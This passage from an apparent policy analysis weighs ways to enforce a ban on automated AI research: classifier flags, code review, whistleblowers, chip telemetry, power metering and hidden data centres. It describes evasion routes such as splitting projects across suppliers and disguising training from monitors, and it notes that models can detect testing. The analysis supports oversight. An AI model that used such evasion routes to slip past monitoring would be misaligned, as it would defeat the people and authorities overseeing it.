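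A detection rate of 90 percent is also optimistic for a project that a company has split up, because most of the parts look like ordinary programming. Judging linked tasks together helps, as it did with cash deposits. In a second illustrative example, each project has 60 tasks. The classifier flags 5 percent of the tasks in a prohibited project and 1 percent of those in an innocent one, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one task is 95 percent for the prohibited project (1 − 0.95^60) and 45 percent for the innocent one (1 − 0.99^60).

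A rule of investigating every project with a flag would therefore bring inspectors to almost half of all innocent projects. The number of flags is more informative, since a prohibited project gets 3 on average and an innocent one 0.6. Inspectors could wait for a second or third flag before they investigate:

| Flags needed | Prohibited projects investigated | Innocent projects investigated |
|---|---|---|
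| 1 | 95% | 45% |
| 2 | 81% | 12% |
| 3 | 58% | 2% |

Even with three flags, most investigations would be of permitted projects. If 100 of 100,000 projects were prohibited, inspectors would investigate 58 of those 100 and about 2,200 permitted ones.

Real errors would not be independent. A payments company that trains its own models sends many requests that resemble AI research, so it would collect flags much faster than a bakery that wants a website. The calculation also assumes that someone knows which 60 tasks belong together. If a company divides them equally among three suppliers that do not share information, each supplier sees 20. The chance that any of the three counts at least three flags is about 21 percent, compared with 58 percent for an authority that sees all the tasks.

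For human credit, inspectors who already doubt a claim of authorship could check it against the same logs without depending on the classifier.

### New methods and unexplained gains

A method that halves the cost of training saves the most in large training runs, which need chips that inspectors are likely to monitor. Scher would have developers submit the code for such runs, so that reviewers, probably automated ones, could look for methods that were unknown before the ban. Someone might do the research on a small hidden cluster but would still want to use the resulting method on large, monitored ones.

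The check does not depend on how the company got the method. A technique ends up in the training code whether agents found it through 60 harmless-looking tasks or a foreign laboratory found it in a single project. However, the review would miss training on secret chips and smaller runs that the authority does not monitor. Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as new, since many programmers would regard AlphaEvolve's faster kernel as maintenance rather than a new method.

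A review of training runs provides much weaker evidence under a law that forbids only automated research, because the company could say that its staff invented the method.

Inspectors could also test finished models. If an agreement limits both computing and research, models should improve slowly or not at all, and an unexplained gain would suggest that someone has broken or avoided a rule, whatever method they used. Such a gain could justify an investigation but could not prove a violation. Scher warns that nobody can reliably predict how good a model should be from what went into it, and models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

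A test of capabilities alone could also miss the improvement that the company in the example wants. Suppose its project succeeds, and it uses the more efficient method to train a model as good as the last one with half the computing, which frees the other half of its chips for something else. The test scores would not change, so inspectors would have to compare them with the amount of computing used in each training run.

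### Whistleblowers and interviews

A whistleblower can reveal a purpose that is not apparent from the code. Scher recommends anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards and possibly asylum for informants and their families. The model for the rewards is a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

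Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers work less well against avoidance. A whistleblower promised a share of the penalty gets nothing if a court decides that the company complied with the law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how this left AI employees without help. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about dangers that were not yet illegal. An employee who reported a plan to divide a project into permitted tasks could also lack protection, unless the law covered reports of attempts to get around the ban.

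Retaliation is also hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can show there was one. Koch (2026) regards OpenAI's more recent firings as a warning about self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. California's AI safety law protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group.

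Inspectors can interview staff instead of waiting for someone to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors this right at the facilities they visit. Under a research ban, they could ask an engineer why the company divided a project as it did, or ask a researcher how she arrived at a method. Scher suggests research into better lie detection to make the answers more credible. The CIA and NSA use polygraphs on all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

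Both mechanisms weaken as agents take over the work. A project with 50 researchers has 50 potential informants, most of whom will have a good idea of its aim. If an agent coordinates the tasks, perhaps only two managers know the plan.

### What the chips themselves reveal

Inspectors could get evidence from chips even if people stay silent. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether inspectors could recognize training from readings that Nvidia chips already report. They recorded nine values once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the model or its data. Their roughly 1,400 recordings came from nine types of chip and covered training, normal use of finished models, and other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

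Rahman and Tajdari's classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it mistook other work for training in 3.06 percent of cases. Over five rounds, they then disguised the training and improved the classifier in response. They tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after training it only on the others. When the disguised training used several chips, the classifier detected it at least 99.6 percent of the time. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings, it detected training 43 to 87 percent of the time.

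Training is difficult to disguise because it requires computation that running a model does not. For every piece of text, the training software first computes the model's prediction and then calculates how to adjust the model's weights. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first. An evader can spread this extra work over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

The results depend on trustworthy readings, but today the readings pass through software that the chips' owner controls. The chips would need a tamper-resistant way to report readings, an authenticated channel so that nobody could substitute old ones, and protection for the monitoring software. A 3 percent false-alarm rate is also high for continuous monitoring. If it held in a data center where 10,000 chips only serve customers, about 300 of them would look like training chips in any half minute, so inspectors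 would have to watch for chips that trigger the alarm repeatedly.

Inspectors could measure the electricity that chips draw from the outside, instead of relying on the chips' own reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, use of finished models and other work with 97 percent accuracy. The disguises they tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. But the method requires physical access to the chips, and probably inspectors who are always on site.

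A power meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Over a full day, it could also detect at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise the paper found. In small tests, that disguise raised the computing needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. But all the power data came from simulations, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

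These methods would help enforce a limit on large training runs, but they are little help in detecting the four routes. Each detects training, but enforcing a ban on automated research requires knowing who designed a training run and why. The agents' own work, such as writing code and interpreting results, looks like the normal use of a finished model. The experiments can also be small. In the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, the meter was used to detect one dominant training run, and the background included several smaller ones even when there was no violation. A night of autoresearch on one chip would not stand out from that background.

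### Undeclared chips

Inspectors can read the code, requests and telemetry only at sites they know about. Secret chips are the main gap because a project that uses them escapes all of these checks. Scher explains that automation makes this gap more serious. At present a covert project needs both chips and skilled people, who may talk, move away or attract attention by disappearing. Once AI systems can do the research, such a project needs only chips, which can run both the agents and the experiments.

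*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center can be before inspectors can no longer find it. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, so satellites can usually spot it. With 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

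The MIRI treaty would require registration above 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites can reliably find only sites with at least 10,000, more than 600 times that limit. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, which assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner takes precautions.

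Inspectors could also check ownership records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Nobody knows how many of those are in secret projects, and most probably belong to small, law-abiding owners. But a million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, and a server of that size would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study.

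Around 500 data centers already have more than 10 megawatts of power, and any of them could house part of a distributed cluster, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests looking for data centers using suppliers' documents, infrared images, social media posts and inspections of suspicious sites, but expects that those underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters, which use enough electricity to conceal a large data center.

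New chips are easier to control because only a few factories can make them. If an agreement tracked every new chip, the untracked chips would eventually all be old ones, which wear out. But better training methods make old chips more useful, so a leak of restricted research would keep the untracked chips useful for longer.

Inspectors need a way to find a suspicious site and a right to enter it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, which may not refuse. No country has ever used this right. A similar right would not cover the foreign partner in the running example, even if inspectors knew where it was.

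### Surveillance and trade secrets

Several of the mechanisms in Scher's catalog would be unpleasant to live with, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, secured offices without personal phones, and sting operations. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and recommends automated checks that involve a person only when necessary. Even with that safeguard, the classifier in the screening example, with 100,000 false alarms a day, would expose many innocent people's work to human reviewers. Judging linked tasks together would reduce the false alarms, but it would require the authority to connect each customer's requests across suppliers, which is itself a form of surveillance.

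Companies and governments would also worry about their secrets. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the access that reassures one side can also reveal what the other wants to hide. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley thinks better analysis may not help, because an AI system that detects more violations can also infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected country then offers less access, which leaves the other side less certain and leads it to demand more access.

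AI research poses an additional difficulty because the evidence inspectors need is often the secret itself. An inspector who confirms that a company's training code contains a new method has seen the method, which may fit on a page. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could verify compliance without requiring governments or companies to reveal their secrets. One example would be a code review that reports only "new training algorithm found". Daley agrees with the aim but considers such tools unproven against a hostile state, and proposes that rivals test them together before negotiating a treaty. Koonin (2026) is more skeptical and thinks the verification problem makes AI development fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

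In the United States, a company might also go to court to protect its trade secrets. Lawfare notes that judges have protected trade secrets from government interference in cases involving Monsanto and Philip Morris, but that there is little guidance on which regulations would go too far.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

The First Amendment's protection of free speech would restrict what a US ban could cover. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) expects it to protect academic AI research and probably, to a lesser degree, commercial research. If the government classified AI research and stopped people from publishing it, courts would treat this as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which they presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and nobody has yet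 demonstrated that kind of harm from AI research.

The closest precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. The courts sided with him because he was using the code to communicate with other researchers. Neither decision binds courts nationwide.

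Mark and Scher think that careful drafting could overcome many of these problems. Courts have often upheld restrictions on software when the government was concerned with what the software does, not what it expresses. A licensing system is more likely to be upheld if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and requires the government to justify each refusal. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a summary on MIRI's website, presents the analysis as a starting point because the subject is outside the expertise of the MIRI team that supervised it.

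Most of these objections concern publication. A company that wants to keep its training method secret is not asking to publish anything, and a rule about what agents may do on its chips looks more like a regulation of conduct. Such a rule would seem to have a better chance in court than the clause in the MIRI treaty against publishing and teaching banned research. (Searches and permanent auditors would raise a separate question under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.)

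Scher also expects fewer legal and moral objections to close monitoring of AI systems than of people. This is an argument for banning only automated research, but inspectors would still have to monitor staff to detect AI research credited to people.

### Routes and mechanisms

The table assumes that the authority has full access to the company at home and none to its foreign partner.

| Mechanism | Task splitting | Generic instructions | Foreign experiments | Human credit |
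|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted code review | Good, since it covers the combined code | Good, since it shows what the program is for | Finds only the imported method | Rarely shows who had the idea |
| Monitoring of agent requests | Poor for single tasks, better for linked ones | Poor, as innocent customers send the same requests | Works only if the agents run on monitored chips | Can show that an agent proposed the result |
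| Review of training runs for new methods | Finds the finished method | Finds new methods, but may pass faster code as maintenance | Finds the method once the company uses it at home | No help if people may do the research |
| Record-keeping | Preserves the overall plan | Connects the job to its project | Preserves contracts and payments | Exposes later changes, but not entries that were false from the start |
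| Tests for unexplained gains | May show a gain, but not the project behind it | May show a gain, but misses pure cost savings | May show a gain, but not where it came from | No help if human research could explain the gain |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Can reveal the purpose if someone knows the plan | Can reveal why the company wanted the result | Can reveal the arrangement with the partner | Can reveal who did the work if staff are candid |
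| Chip telemetry | Detects training, but cannot link experiments | Detects training, but not its purpose | Does not cover the partner's chips | Cannot show who designed an experiment |
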